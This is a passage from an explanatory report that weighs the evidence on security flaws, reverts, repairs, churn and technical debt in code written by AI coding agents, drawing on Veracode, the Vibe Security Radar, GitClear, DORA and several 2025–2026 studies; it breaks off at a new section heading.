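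| SQL injection | Turn typed text into part of a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | Make typed text run as a program in another visitor's browser | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | Write false entries into the software's record of events | 12% | 12.6% |

Models do well where a familiar safe pattern exists, such as the question mark in the invoice query. To prevent log injection, a programmer has to know which text came from a user and trace it to the log, perhaps through several functions. Preventing cross-site scripting can require the same tracing, although modern web frameworks often make the text safe automatically.

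The six-point gain is hard to reconcile with these rates. Vonk points out that the four October figures average 50.4%, well below the headline 62%. If Veracode kept its 80 tasks, with 20 for each flaw, the two averages should be equal. The July report has the same problem. Its large, medium and small models averaged 53%, 51% and 51%, yet the overall average was 56%. An overall average can't be higher than the average of every group in it, so the headline figures and the breakdowns must cover different models or weight the tasks differently. Veracode also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the gain may come from the choice of models.

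The top score has also improved less than Veracode (2026) suggests. The report compares the new high of 73% with a previous high of 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% in October 2025. The best score has therefore risen by one point in a year, which is less than the 1.25 points that each of the 80 tasks is worth.

Veracode's tests show what a model does by default with a small piece of code, but they are less informative about agents at work. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) acknowledges that the company tested models on their own, without the tools or human review they would have in practice. The models also had no surrounding project to read. On Vonk's website, for example, the sign-up form rejects line breaks, which an attacker would need to forge a log entry. A model given only the logging function has no information about such a check, and a scanner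 might flag code that is safe in that project. Some of the code behind the very low scores for log injection may therefore be harmless.

Veracode sells scanners like the one that grades these tests, and it recommends its products in press releases as part of the remedy. This commercial interest is a reason for Veracode to publish its task weights, particularly when the headline doesn't match the tables.

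### Tracing public vulnerabilities to AI tools

A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology started the Vibe Security Radar in May 2025 to find holes in released software rather than in benchmark code, which never reaches users. Its founder, Hanqing Zhao, explained the method in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

The team collects entries from the CVE catalogue and other public lists of vulnerabilities, then looks for the commit that repaired each one. The repair shows which lines were at fault, and the project's history shows which earlier commit introduced the problem. The team flags that commit if it has an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or the email address of a coding bot. AI agents then examine the project's history to decide whether the AI-written code contributed to the vulnerability.

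By March 24, 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* listed 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI tools, up from the 74 that Infosecurity Magazine reported. The team found them by scanning 46,831 public entries and rates 43 of them as high or critical in severity.

Two of the entries come from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can control through chat services. Its owner can list the users allowed to give it orders. In one version, the code checked this list against both a user's fixed ID and their chosen display name, so an attacker could give orders by using an approved ID as a display name. In another, the code accepted orders from everyone if the list was empty. Both versions would have passed tests with an approved user and an ordinary stranger, as long as the list wasn't empty.

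A third entry describes a critical security hole in Anchorr, a program used with the chat service Discord. A Discord user with no special rights could plant text in a menu, and when someone opened the page, that text would run as a program and could fetch all the passwords and keys in Anchorr's settings. The code had Claude Code's signature and was in the released software.

The Radar's entry for Anchorr explains how an attacker could steal those secrets but does not record a theft. Zhao and colleagues cite reports that attackers have exploited other AI-written code. The reports describe access keys left in plain text and faults in login systems.

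The count of 78 misses many cases. Copilot's suggestions inside a code editor leave no signature, and some developers remove the signatures that other tools add. OpenClaw has more than 300 published security warnings and relies heavily on AI-written code, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases there. Only 24% of the entries the team scanned came with a fix, and it can't trace a vulnerability without one. Many vulnerabilities never get a public entry, and others are still undiscovered. Hanqing Zhao estimates the true number in open-source software at 400 to 700, or five to ten times what the team detects. The count could also include some mistakes, since an AI model makes the final check and the team warns of possible errors on the Radar's page.

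Most of the 46,831 entries have no fix to trace, and many AI-written commits have no signature, so 78 out of 46,831, or 0.17%, is not the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI. Judging how risky AI-written code is would also require knowing how much of it there is. Claude Code appears on the Radar more often than any other tool, but it is widely used and always signs its commits, so its lead doesn't mean that its code is worse.

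The same problem affects the trend. The team counted six new AI-linked vulnerabilities in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, but people were also using AI to write more code over that period. Hanqing Zhao said that Claude Code alone had accounted for over 4% of one month's public commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and that its share was still rising.

The Radar can't show whether a rise in vulnerabilities comes from more AI use or from more holes per line, because it has no count of the AI-written lines projects accept each month. It also dates each vulnerability by its publication, which may come long after the merge, so a high monthly count can reflect older code or a more thorough search. Scanning a known set of merged pull requests does give a rate of insecure patterns, because the amount of code scanned is known.

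## What happens to AI-written changes in the months after they are merged?

Most AI-written changes stay in place, and over the first months developers rewrite or delete them about as often as human-written ones. But they may need more bug fixes. Researchers who looked most directly for repairs found them roughly 50% to 60% more often in AI-written code than in human-written code. Repairs were uncommon in both kinds of code, and one of the two results changes depending on what counts as a bug fix.

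The evidence comes from public projects, whose histories record every later change to a file. Much of it draws on one collection of pull requests, AIDev, which covers the coding agents OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code up to the middle of 2025. Studies based on AIDev can't fully confirm one another because they share data, and the agents it covers were much weaker than today's.

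### How many detectable faults remain

Liu and colleagues traced faults through 302,579 commits that five AI tools made in 6,299 public projects. They included a commit only if the project's records named the tool, for example as co-author. They ran static analysis on the changed files as they stood just before and just after each commit. They counted an issue as new if it appeared only in the later version and on a line that the commit had changed. Comparing the two versions kept them from attributing old faults in the same file to the AI tool.

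About 9.1% of the commits (27,677) introduced at least one issue. Together they introduced 484,366 issues, an average of more than 17 each. Code smells made up 89.3% of the issues, functional faults 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. Only about one commit in 180 introduced a functional fault that the tools could detect. The tools can detect an undefined variable like the one in Firecrawl, but not a logic error like the December invoice fault.

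The AI tools also cleaned up existing code, removing slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The method overstates fixes, since it counts an issue that disappears as fixed even if the commit only deleted the code around it.

Next, the researchers looked for each new issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still there. The rate was similar for newer and older issues, at 21.3% for those less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If projects removed issues steadily, few of the oldest would remain. This suggests that an issue either disappears early or stays, although the older and newer issues come from different mixes of tools and projects.

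These figures are rough. Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand and found that 85.9% were real and that 84.8% were correctly labeled as surviving or gone. Their accuracy figures imply that the automated check missed about 19% of the surviving issues and wrongly reported about 12% of the vanished ones as surviving. If those error rates hold across the whole dataset, the true survival rate would be closer to 16% than the reported 22.7%. An issue also counts as gone if someone deletes the file without fixing the fault.

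The study also has no human baseline, so readers can't tell from it whether 9.1% or 22.7% is high. Human programmers leave code smells too, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which these stayed in the code for a long time. Two other studies compare AI-written and human code for insecure patterns, but their main results are opposite.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests and found at least one security smell in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, ran the security scanner Semgrep before and after each commit in 182 projects. Per changed line, agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people's commits, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious kind.

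Kraishan's search is crude because it relies on text patterns that suggest one of eight weaknesses, such as a password written directly into the code. It can't distinguish a real password from a dummy one or detect missing code, such as an absent check that an invoice belongs to the customer who asks for it. An early version of one pattern matched ordinary import lines and inflated the count for its category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

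The share of pull requests with a smell also depends on their size. Claude Code's share was 9.5%, about twice the human share, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a typical human pull request. Per line, the difference in smells between each agent and people was negligible. Kraishan's data therefore show little difference in the first half of 2025, while Xia and Miller's show a moderate difference over the following year. Xia and Miller's result deserves more weight because Semgrep accounts for the code's structure and their analysis accounts for differences between projects, although Semgrep also raises false alarms.

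### Reverts in the first 90 days

A revert is the clearest sign that a project regrets a merge. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts:

| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
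| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have rates that differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain, with Codex lower and Devin higher. Codex supplies three-quarters of the agents' pull requests, so a single figure for "AI-written code" would mostly describe Codex. The rate for all five agents together works out to about 7.7%, much lower than the human rate. Without Codex, the other four average about 13%, slightly higher than the human rate.

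Even the separate figures are hard to interpret. Kraishan counted a revert when a later commit to the pull request's most-changed file had a message that looked like a revert. The study describes no check that the commit undid that pull request, so the count for a busy file could include reverts of other people's work. The method also misses cases where a developer rewrites bad code without calling it a revert. And projects sometimes revert sound code, for instance because they no longer want the feature.

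The comparison with people is also limited by differences between projects. All the human pull requests come from 810 projects where agents were also active, but more than half of the agents' merged pull requests come from other projects. Codex's low revert rate may therefore partly reflect the projects that used it. For example, a developer working alone may repair a faulty change that a larger team would revert first.

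Ninety days is also a short time for a latent defect to surface. If the online shop merged the code for its invoice download in March, Kraishan's study would count the change as a success in June, months before the fault appeared in December.

### When nobody changes the code

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, recorded every later commit, whatever its purpose, to 508 files that agents created in 100 projects and 508 files that people created in the same projects and period. They tracked the files until the end of January 2026, which gave each one at least six months of history.

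In the first month, the AI-written files received about half as many commits as the human-written ones. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole observation period, the AI-written files received 1,543 commits, 9% fewer than the 1,695 for the human-written files. Changes to the AI-written files also affected a smaller part of each file.

The simplest explanation is that the files were good. If the invoice download works and customers want nothing more from it, nobody has a reason to open the file. But the file would also go untouched if no customer ever used the download, because any faults would never surface.

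Developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand. Suppose someone at the shop needs invoices in a second format and can't follow the agent's code. She might write a separate download instead of extending the first. The agent's file would show no maintenance, but the shop would have two copies of the same logic to keep consistent. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that disuse or avoidance could explain their result. They also point out that teams may keep agents away from the most important files, which tend to need the most attention.

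Project histories don't record how often code runs or why a developer left it alone, so they can't show which of these explanations is right. Low maintenance can also help faults survive, because an unused variable or a swallowed error can stay for months in a file that nobody opens. The surviving issues that Liu and colleagues found are therefore compatible with the rarely changed files in Sawada and colleagues' sample.

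Counting changes by file can also mislead because a file usually contains code by several authors. A commit to an AI-written file may change only lines that a person added later. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) avoided this problem by tracking 648,959 individual lines from 2,794 pull requests. With each pull request weighted equally, projects had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines by the end of 2025. Within the same projects, the agents' lines changed at a rate about 17% lower than human lines. When each line was weighted equally instead, a few very large pull requests dominated the results and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

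Xia and Miller also tracked individual lines of code up to May 2026. Projects changed lines written by agents at an 11% higher rate than lines written by humans, but the margin of error runs from 15% lower to 45% higher. Neither study suggests that projects quickly discard AI-written code.

Churn figures that adjust for the size of a change can exaggerate how stable AI-written code is compared with human code. Kraishan measured churn as the number of later commits to a pull request's most-changed file per 100 lines changed in the pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. For a pull request of typical size in each group, both rates amount to two or three later commits. Claude Code's rate is lower mainly because its pull requests were much larger.

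### Repairs to the change itself

Later changes are evidence of a defect only if they repair something, so Sawada and colleagues sorted later commits by purpose. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of commits to AI-written files and 16.8% of commits to human-written files, while new features made up 21.8% and 15.1%, respectively. An automatic classifier with a precision of about 78% assigned the labels, and the study counted bug fixes anywhere in a file, regardless of who had written the faulty lines.

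To find repairs to each merged change, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, first listed the later pull requests labelled as fixes in AIDev that were merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. They then gave both changes to a language model to classify whether the later one repaired something the earlier one had introduced. A researcher checked 60 of the repairs identified this way and confirmed 54, with the same accuracy for agents and people.

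The researchers could observe 4,505 merged agent pull requests for the full 30 days. Of these, 22.9% had a later fix in the same file, but the second step showed that only 4.5% had a fix that repaired the original change. In roughly four out of five merges followed by a fix in the same file, the fix was for something else.

The researchers compared merges by agents and people from the same months. They found a repair for 3.68% of the agents' merges and 2.34% of the human ones, a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Within the same projects, an agent's merge was about 1.6 times as likely to need a repair as a person's, with a margin of error from about 1.1 to 2.4. The common cut-off date left very few merges by Cursor and no repairs to Copilot's work, so the result describes mainly Codex and Devin. It also leaves out any fault that took more than 30 days to repair.

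Xia and Miller followed code for longer and reached a similar result. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. Corrective changes, which include security fixes and reverts as well as bug fixes, were 49% more frequent for the agents' lines after adjusting for project and file type, with a margin of error from 5% to 112%. The gap appeared soon after the merge and then stayed about the same.

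Xia and Miller also found that agents' code changed at a higher rate, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. That rate was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed merges. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, an agent's pull request that took ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a repair, perhaps because changes that were hard to finish were also hard to get right. Neither pattern proves a cause. Projects that skip review, for example, may differ in many other ways.

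In Sawada and colleagues' sample, people made 83% of the later commits to AI-written files, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents submitted 70% of the repairs to their own merged changes. These findings are compatible because most later commits aren't repairs of the original change. Neither figure includes the time a person may have to spend noticing a fault and asking the agent to fix it.

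### One dataset, different answers

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed up their line-by-line study with *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They applied approximate versions of five research designs to the same data, including the designs used by Kraishan, by Sawada and colleagues, and by Xia and Miller. Several of the original results reappeared, but a single change in method could often weaken or reverse them.

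One such choice is how to identify bug fixes. Many researchers search commit messages for words such as "fix", but one message in the dataset began with "fix" although the commit only changed code formatting. Rahman and colleagues compared such keyword rules and language models with labels that people had assigned by hand. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the keyword rules scored 0.38, language models scored about 0.7, and two people scored 0.68 when compared with each other.

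The choice of labeling method affects Xia and Miller's main result. When Rahman and colleagues ran their version of the analysis with keyword labels, agents' code had a corrective rate 32% lower than human code. With language-model labels, the rate was 37% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Xia and Miller had used a more careful mix of rules and a language model, which scored 0.94 against one researcher's labels for 100 commits. Their result therefore doesn't depend on crude keyword matching, but it still needs to be confirmed on other data.

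After correcting for the language models' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that repairs made up about a quarter of the commits that changed agents' code, and about the same share of those that changed human code. This doesn't contradict Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who instead measured how many merges needed a repair and checked each repair individually. That measure could not be reproduced from the shared data.

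Results also depend on whether an analysis treats each changed line as a separate observation. If a developer reformats a 1,000-line file, one decision changes all 1,000 lines, and counting them separately will make chance differences look real. Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code across projects in 22 ways. When they treated lines as independent, 15 of the comparisons showed Devin's code changing sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, no more than randomly shuffled labels would produce.

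One pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and the project later changed only 4.8% of those lines. Devin's code therefore looks durable when counted by line, but slightly less durable than human code when counted by pull request. Both counts are correct, but the count by pull request is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know how the next merge is likely to turn out.

Projects also differ greatly from one another. The differences in churn that Kraishan reported between agents and people disappeared when Rahman and colleagues compared code only within the same projects. Only 31 projects had both Devin and human code, so the comparison could have detected only a very large difference, and the question is still open for Devin. Code from the other four agents, mostly Copilot's, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly all their analyses.

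Even within one project, agents and people may have received different kinds of work, which could bias the comparison either way. The verified repairs are the best evidence so far that merged AI-written code had more faults than human-written code from the same projects, but the difference is small and the agents date from early 2025.

### Faults that developers admit to

Developers write down some of the technical debt in merged code, often in nearby comments that begin with a marker such as TODO or FIXME, meaning that something still needs work. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript code for comments that mentioned AI-generated code. In 81 of the 6,540 distinct comments, developers also acknowledged technical debt.

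One developer wrote, "Copilot suggested this function (I have no clue what the regex is doing)". A regex is a compact pattern for matching text, and a wrong one can accept or reject the wrong input without any error message. Other developers noted that they had not tested the generated code or that it did not work at all.

Al Mujahid and Imran sorted the 81 comments by the role that developers gave the AI tool. In 34, the developer was unsure whether the code was right and put off checking it. In 22, the developer blamed the tool for an actual problem, such as faulty or redundant code. Another 19 described AI as helping to reduce debt, for example by writing missing tests, and the remaining six were unclear.

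Missing tests or checks accounted for 21% of the comments, compared with 2% in an earlier study of developers' comments about technical debt in general. This is consistent with code being quick to produce and slow to verify. The comparison is tentative because there were only 81 comments, and the search favoured developers who mention AI and use one of a few standard markers.

The comments can't show how common such debt is, because developers can't comment on faults they haven't noticed. But the comments do show that developers knowingly accept some latent defects. The person who merges the code postpones the work of fixing them, and whoever next has to change that function may have to do it.

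### The same issue, fixed twice

A fairer comparison would give agents and people the same job. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a comparison. The paper is a registered report, a research plan published before any results, although its title sounds like a finding.

One planned study will start with issues that people fixed before 2021, when the projects were unlikely to contain AI-written code. For each issue, the researchers will restore the project to its state just before the human fix and ask an agent to write its own fix, without access to the human version or the project's later history. They plan to test agents built on GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5. They will then use static analysis tools to measure complexity, duplication and other signs of technical debt in both versions, for single fixes and across successive releases.

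This design removes the problem of agents and people receiving different tasks, but the human fixes have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Also, no team will use or maintain the agents' versions, so the researchers will have to infer future costs from measurements of the code.

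## Do whole codebases get worse when teams adopt AI coding tools?

Codebases often become more complex after a team adopts an AI coding tool, but it is uncertain how much of that the tool causes. In the most careful study, code complexity rose by about 42% and static analysis warnings by about 30% in projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Some of that rise comes from having more code, and one of the study's three statistical methods showed no increase.

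### Problems that no single change contains

Studies that track individual pull requests, for example by counting reverts, can miss structural defects that build up over many changes. Suppose the online shop has a function that calculates delivery charges. Over a year, agents add a student discount, a surcharge for islands, an exception for heavy parcels and twenty more rules. Each change adds one condition, passes its tests and looks reasonable to a reviewer. The function becomes so complicated that it is hard to predict what the next change will do, but no single change is faulty, so none is reverted.

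Duplication can build up in the same way. If three changes each add their own code for formatting a date, a reviewer who reads one of them may not know about the other two. Researchers can find such problems by measuring the whole codebase before and after a team adopts an AI tool.

Codebases also grow and collect warnings without AI, so researchers need comparison projects. Suppose a project has 200 warnings when it adopts a tool and 300 a year later, while a similar project without the tool goes from 200 to 240. If the first project would also have reached 240 without the tool, the tool added 60 warnings, 25% more than the expected 240. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Researchers can't observe how the first project would have developed without the tool, but they can check whether the two projects were developing similarly before adoption.

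### Cursor in 806 projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to public projects on GitHub. Developers can store instructions for Cursor in a configuration file, and the study used the first commit of such a file as the date of adoption. It found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 and had at least ten stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer.

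To find comparison projects, the researchers estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor, based on its age and activity. They looked at each of the previous six months separately to tell a growing project from a shrinking one of the same size. They matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language but had not adopted Cursor. They used the months without Cursor to predict how each adopter would have developed without it.

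| Measure | Average difference from prediction | Pattern after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% | Large rise that faded after two months |
| Commits per month | +3%, not statistically significant | Rise in the first two months only |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | Lasting rise |
| Code complexity | +42% | Lasting rise |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, not statistically significant | No clear change |

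In the first month, projects added roughly three to five times as many lines as predicted. The complexity score counts conditions, loops and similar branches, and gives extra weight to those nested inside others, so each new rule would raise the score of the shop's delivery function. He and colleagues acknowledge that such scores were designed for human-written code and may suit AI-written code less well.

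### More code or more complicated code?

The complexity score and the warning count are totals for the whole codebase, so both rise as a project grows, even if the new code is as good as the old. He et al. therefore fitted another model that accounts for the codebase's size and for its complexity or warnings a month earlier. In this model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher.

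Complexity therefore seems to have risen by more than the added code explains, though by much less than 42%. The rest of the 42% can't be attributed to code size, because the original model already controlled for lines of code. The two models differ in other ways, such as whether they account for the previous month, and these choices affect the estimate.

A different check casts more doubt on the result. In this check, He and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each month's group of adopters and then averaged the estimates. Warnings were about 10% below prediction and complexity about 4% below, and neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers point out that this method is less precise because many of the monthly groups were small. But imprecision alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The margins of error allow for a rise of at most about 14% in warnings and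 20% in complexity, well below the main estimates. The researchers prefer their main method because it uses more of the data, but they advise caution about the quality results.

Other checks support the main result. The rises were larger in projects where people who had edited the Cursor configuration made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor were the cause. They also appeared in projects with at least ten commits a month, so they don't come only from projects that became inactive.

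Even so, teams chose when to adopt Cursor. A team might adopt it just as work begins on many new features, which would add code and complexity with or without AI. Matching projects on past activity can't account for such plans. Some of the comparison projects probably used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT too, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice, which may already include AI.

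He and colleagues also found that projects tended to add fewer lines in the month after their complexity rose. This could help explain why the gain in speed faded, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain completely. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less. Lines added are a crude measure of progress. Controlled tests of later maintenance can measure more directly whether code is harder to change.

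### Different results in small and large projects

An average over hundreds of projects can hide opposite effects. In *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, Niemeyer and Wessel (2026) studied 1,091 open-source Python projects with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before an event, here the spread of generative AI, with the trend afterwards.

The researchers separated three kinds of technical debt. Code debt usually means untidy or fragile code within individual functions. Design debt concerns how developers divide work among the components of a program, and architectural debt concerns how its main parts depend on each other. In small and medium-sized projects, code debt began to grow faster. In large projects, code debt stayed stable and architectural debt fell faster than before, but design debt rose.

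Large projects may check more strictly for untidy code, or their developers may use AI for reorganisation they had put off. Either could explain part of the pattern. The result for large projects also shows why a single quality score can mislead, since a fall in one kind of debt could cancel out a rise in another.

This method can't isolate the effect of AI as well as a comparison with matched projects can. A popular new checking tool, a change in Python or a shift in who contributes to open-source software could also alter the trend if it came at about the same time.

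### More copied code and less moved code

Much of the public debate about AI and duplication relies on data from GitClear, which sells code analytics to software teams. The company benefits when managers worry about code quality, although it has also published favourable results about AI. GitClear sorts changed lines into types. Moved lines are existing code that a developer has put somewhere else, often so that several parts of a program can share it. Copied lines repeat code that stays where it was. GitClear counts code as churn if developers rewrite or delete it almost immediately.

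GitClear's slides in LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* compare 2022 with 2025:

| Type of change | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New lines | 40.9% | 44.3% |
| Moved lines | 20.6% | 6.9% |
| Copied lines | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| Churn | 3.3% | 5.1% |

Newer GitClear data, covering 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, show the same trend, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). Duplication, counted as five or more consecutive repeated lines, rose by 81%, and moved code fell by 70%. "Legacy refactoring", meaning changes to code that nobody had touched for more than a year, fell by 74%. Code that hides errors, such as the pattern in ArchiveBox where a damaged file produced no warning, became 47% more common.

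The direction of GitClear's figures is more reliable than the exact numbers. In an earlier report on 211 million changed lines, the company found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks during 2024 alone, according to LeadDev. That is hard to reconcile with a rise of 81% over a longer and later period, because both reports counted blocks of five or more lines. The samples differ, and the company may have changed how it counts. Its chief executive, William Harding, sees signs that duplication is levelling off.

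The rise in copying doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues, who found no clear increase in duplication. Their tool usually counted only repeats of at least ten statements or 100 tokens (the small units that make up code), so it would miss a copied block of five short lines. They also measured duplication across the whole codebase, where a recent increase in copying can be hard to detect among the older code.

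A trend over time doesn't show what caused it. Between 2022 and 2026, companies also changed their staff, priorities and programming tools, and the mix of projects in GitClear's data may have changed. The fall in moved code may have begun before most developers used AI. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* puts moved lines at 25% of changes in 2021. If the samples are comparable, the share had already dropped to 20.6% in 2022, and ChatGPT didn't come out until November of that year.

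The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of all commits in the newest data. If these commits were average in size and contained no moved code, and nothing else changed, moved code would fall by 25%, not 70%. AI could still explain the whole fall if its commits are much larger than average or if GitClear misses much of its use. Otherwise, developers must also be moving less code when they work without AI.

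### Total churn and churn per unit of output

GitClear's most direct comparison uses records from the AI tools themselves. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, grouped 2,172 developer-weeks from commercial teams between September and December 2025 by how much each developer used Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code that week. Heavy AI users churned nine times as much code as non-users, which is Harding's headline finding, but they also produced four to ten times as much durable code. GitClear measures durable code with Diff Delta, a score that estimates how much substantial, lasting change a developer makes.

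Dividing the headline figures gives heavy AI users' churn per unit of durable code relative to non-users'. If heavy users produced ten times as much durable code, their churn per unit was 0.9 times that of non-users (9/10). If they produced four times as much, it was 2.25 times (9/4). Heavy users could therefore be slightly less wasteful than non-users or more than twice as wasteful, if the figures are taken at face value.

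The lower end of that range is misleading, because it combines the churn of regular users with the output of the heaviest users. The last column below uses each group's own figures:

| AI use that week | Churned lines | Durable code score | Churned lines per 1,000 points of durable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 221 | 41 |
| Regular | 87 | 938 | 93 |
| Heaviest ("power users") | 173 | 3,084 | 56 |

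Regular users churned about 2.3 times as much per unit of durable code as non-users, and power users about 1.4 times as much, although there were few power users. Both groups therefore had more churn than their higher output explains. Regular users also copied 4.1 times as many lines as non-users, but this was roughly in proportion to their overall output, which was 4.2 times as high.

As with faults, managers need to know the total amount of rework to plan for it, but judging the quality of the code requires the rate per unit of output.

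Neither measure shows that AI caused the difference. Harding suggests that heavy users are more often senior engineers or people at start-ups, who write more code anyway. Regular users' output was only about 25% higher than in the same weeks a year earlier, so a year's increase in AI use can't explain most of their fourfold lead over non-users. Their higher churn may also reflect who they are and what they work on.

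Early churn isn't always a sign of latent defects either. Harding thinks senior developers may be polishing rough AI output before submitting it for review. In that case, some of the churn comes from fixing faults before anyone accepts the code.

### What developers report about failed releases

GitClear measures how developers change code, but not whether the released software fails. DORA, a research programme at Google, asks about failures in a worldwide annual survey of people who build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) includes questions about AI use and delivery stability, which is higher when releases cause fewer problems.

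In the 2024 survey, AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% drop in stability and a 1.5% drop in throughput, the amount of change a team delivers (InfoQ, 2024). But respondents who used more AI also described their code more favourably, with a 25% increase in AI adoption associated with 3.4% higher code quality and 1.8% lower complexity (DORA, 2024).

Releases could still become less stable despite those answers if AI leads teams to release larger changes, which have more chances to break something. Laura Tacho of the developer-analytics company DX gave that explanation to InfoQ. The lower complexity is harder to reconcile with the rise that He and colleagues measured. The two studies looked at different teams, which may explain the difference, but developers may also fail to notice complexity until they have to change the code.

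DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) again found that people who used more AI reported more instability, although they now also reported higher throughput. The survey asked its nearly 5,000 respondents (Google Cloud, 2025) what percentage of releases had degraded the service and needed a repair, and what percentage were unplanned releases to fix a bug that users could see. Because these are percentages, a team that releases twice as often won't score worse unless a larger share of its releases goes wrong.

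The effect was modest. GitClear's list puts it at 0.1 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.17 for individual effectiveness, the largest effect DORA found. If teams' instability scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 would make a team in the middle less stable than about 54% of teams. DORA's lead told TechTarget that these units can't be compared directly with the 2024 percentages, so the surveys don't show whether the problem grew or shrank.

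In the same 2025 survey, 59% of respondents thought AI had improved their code quality and 10% thought it had made it worse. Code can look better to the person writing it and still cause more problems after release. Some of those problems may come from tests, reviews and release procedures that can't keep up with the amount of new code.

A survey can show that a pattern is widespread, including in companies whose code outsiders can't inspect, but it can't trace a failed release to an AI-written line. DORA, quoted by RedMonk (2025), interprets its result to mean that if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one with higher AI adoption will report more instability. Respondents report both their AI adoption and their instability, and they may not know their exact failure rates. Teams under pressure to deliver may also adopt more AI and release less carefully, and the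 survey can adjust only for differences it measures.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) uses the 2025 result to help companies estimate whether AI tools pay for themselves, but it adds no new survey evidence on this point. It calls the time lost to unstable software an "instability tax". In its example, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour, so the expected cost of downtime rises from $1 million to about $1.34 million a year. All these inputs are assumptions, including the one-point rise in the failure rate, so the example shows how to calculate the cost but not how large it usually is.

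DORA describes the instability as a temporary part of learning to use AI. That is possible, but surveys of different people in 2024 and 2025 can't show whether a particular team recovers. More recent evidence comes from CircleCI, which sells a service that runs automated checks and analysed more than 22 million runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports that success rates on teams' main codebases had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing failures sooner. These figures cover only failures that the checks caught, so the recovery doesn't show that fewer hidden faults are getting through.

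## Is AI-written code harder to build on?

Experiments have not found AI-written code measurably harder to build on when it already behaves correctly, but later changes fail more often when it contains hidden faults. In an experiment with almost 2,000 paired trials, coding agents completed later tasks less often when they started from their own earlier work than from human-written code. About nine-tenths of the difference came from cases where the earlier work already failed tests. The structure of agents' code also deteriorates as they extend it, but there is little evidence so far that this makes the next change fail. The experiments used mostly small programs and only a few changes in a row, so they can't rule out problems that build up over years.

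### Inherited failures and structural debt

Suppose an agent has added the invoice download to the online shop, and the owner now wants to let customers download a whole quarter at once. Another agent reuses the existing code, running it once for each month. If that code fails for December, the download for the last quarter fails too. This is an inherited failure, because the new change builds on code that was already faulty.

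Code that behaves correctly can still have structural debt, as with the copied tax calculation in the invoice code. When the tax rate changes, a developer has to update both copies and might miss one.

A test with a December date would reveal the inherited failure, but the second copy of the tax calculation would go undetected by any test of the shop's present behaviour. Complexity rose after projects adopted Cursor, and maintainers have objected to code quality. Both findings suggest that AI tools create structural debt, but neither measures how much harder the next change becomes.

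### What happens to programs as agents extend them

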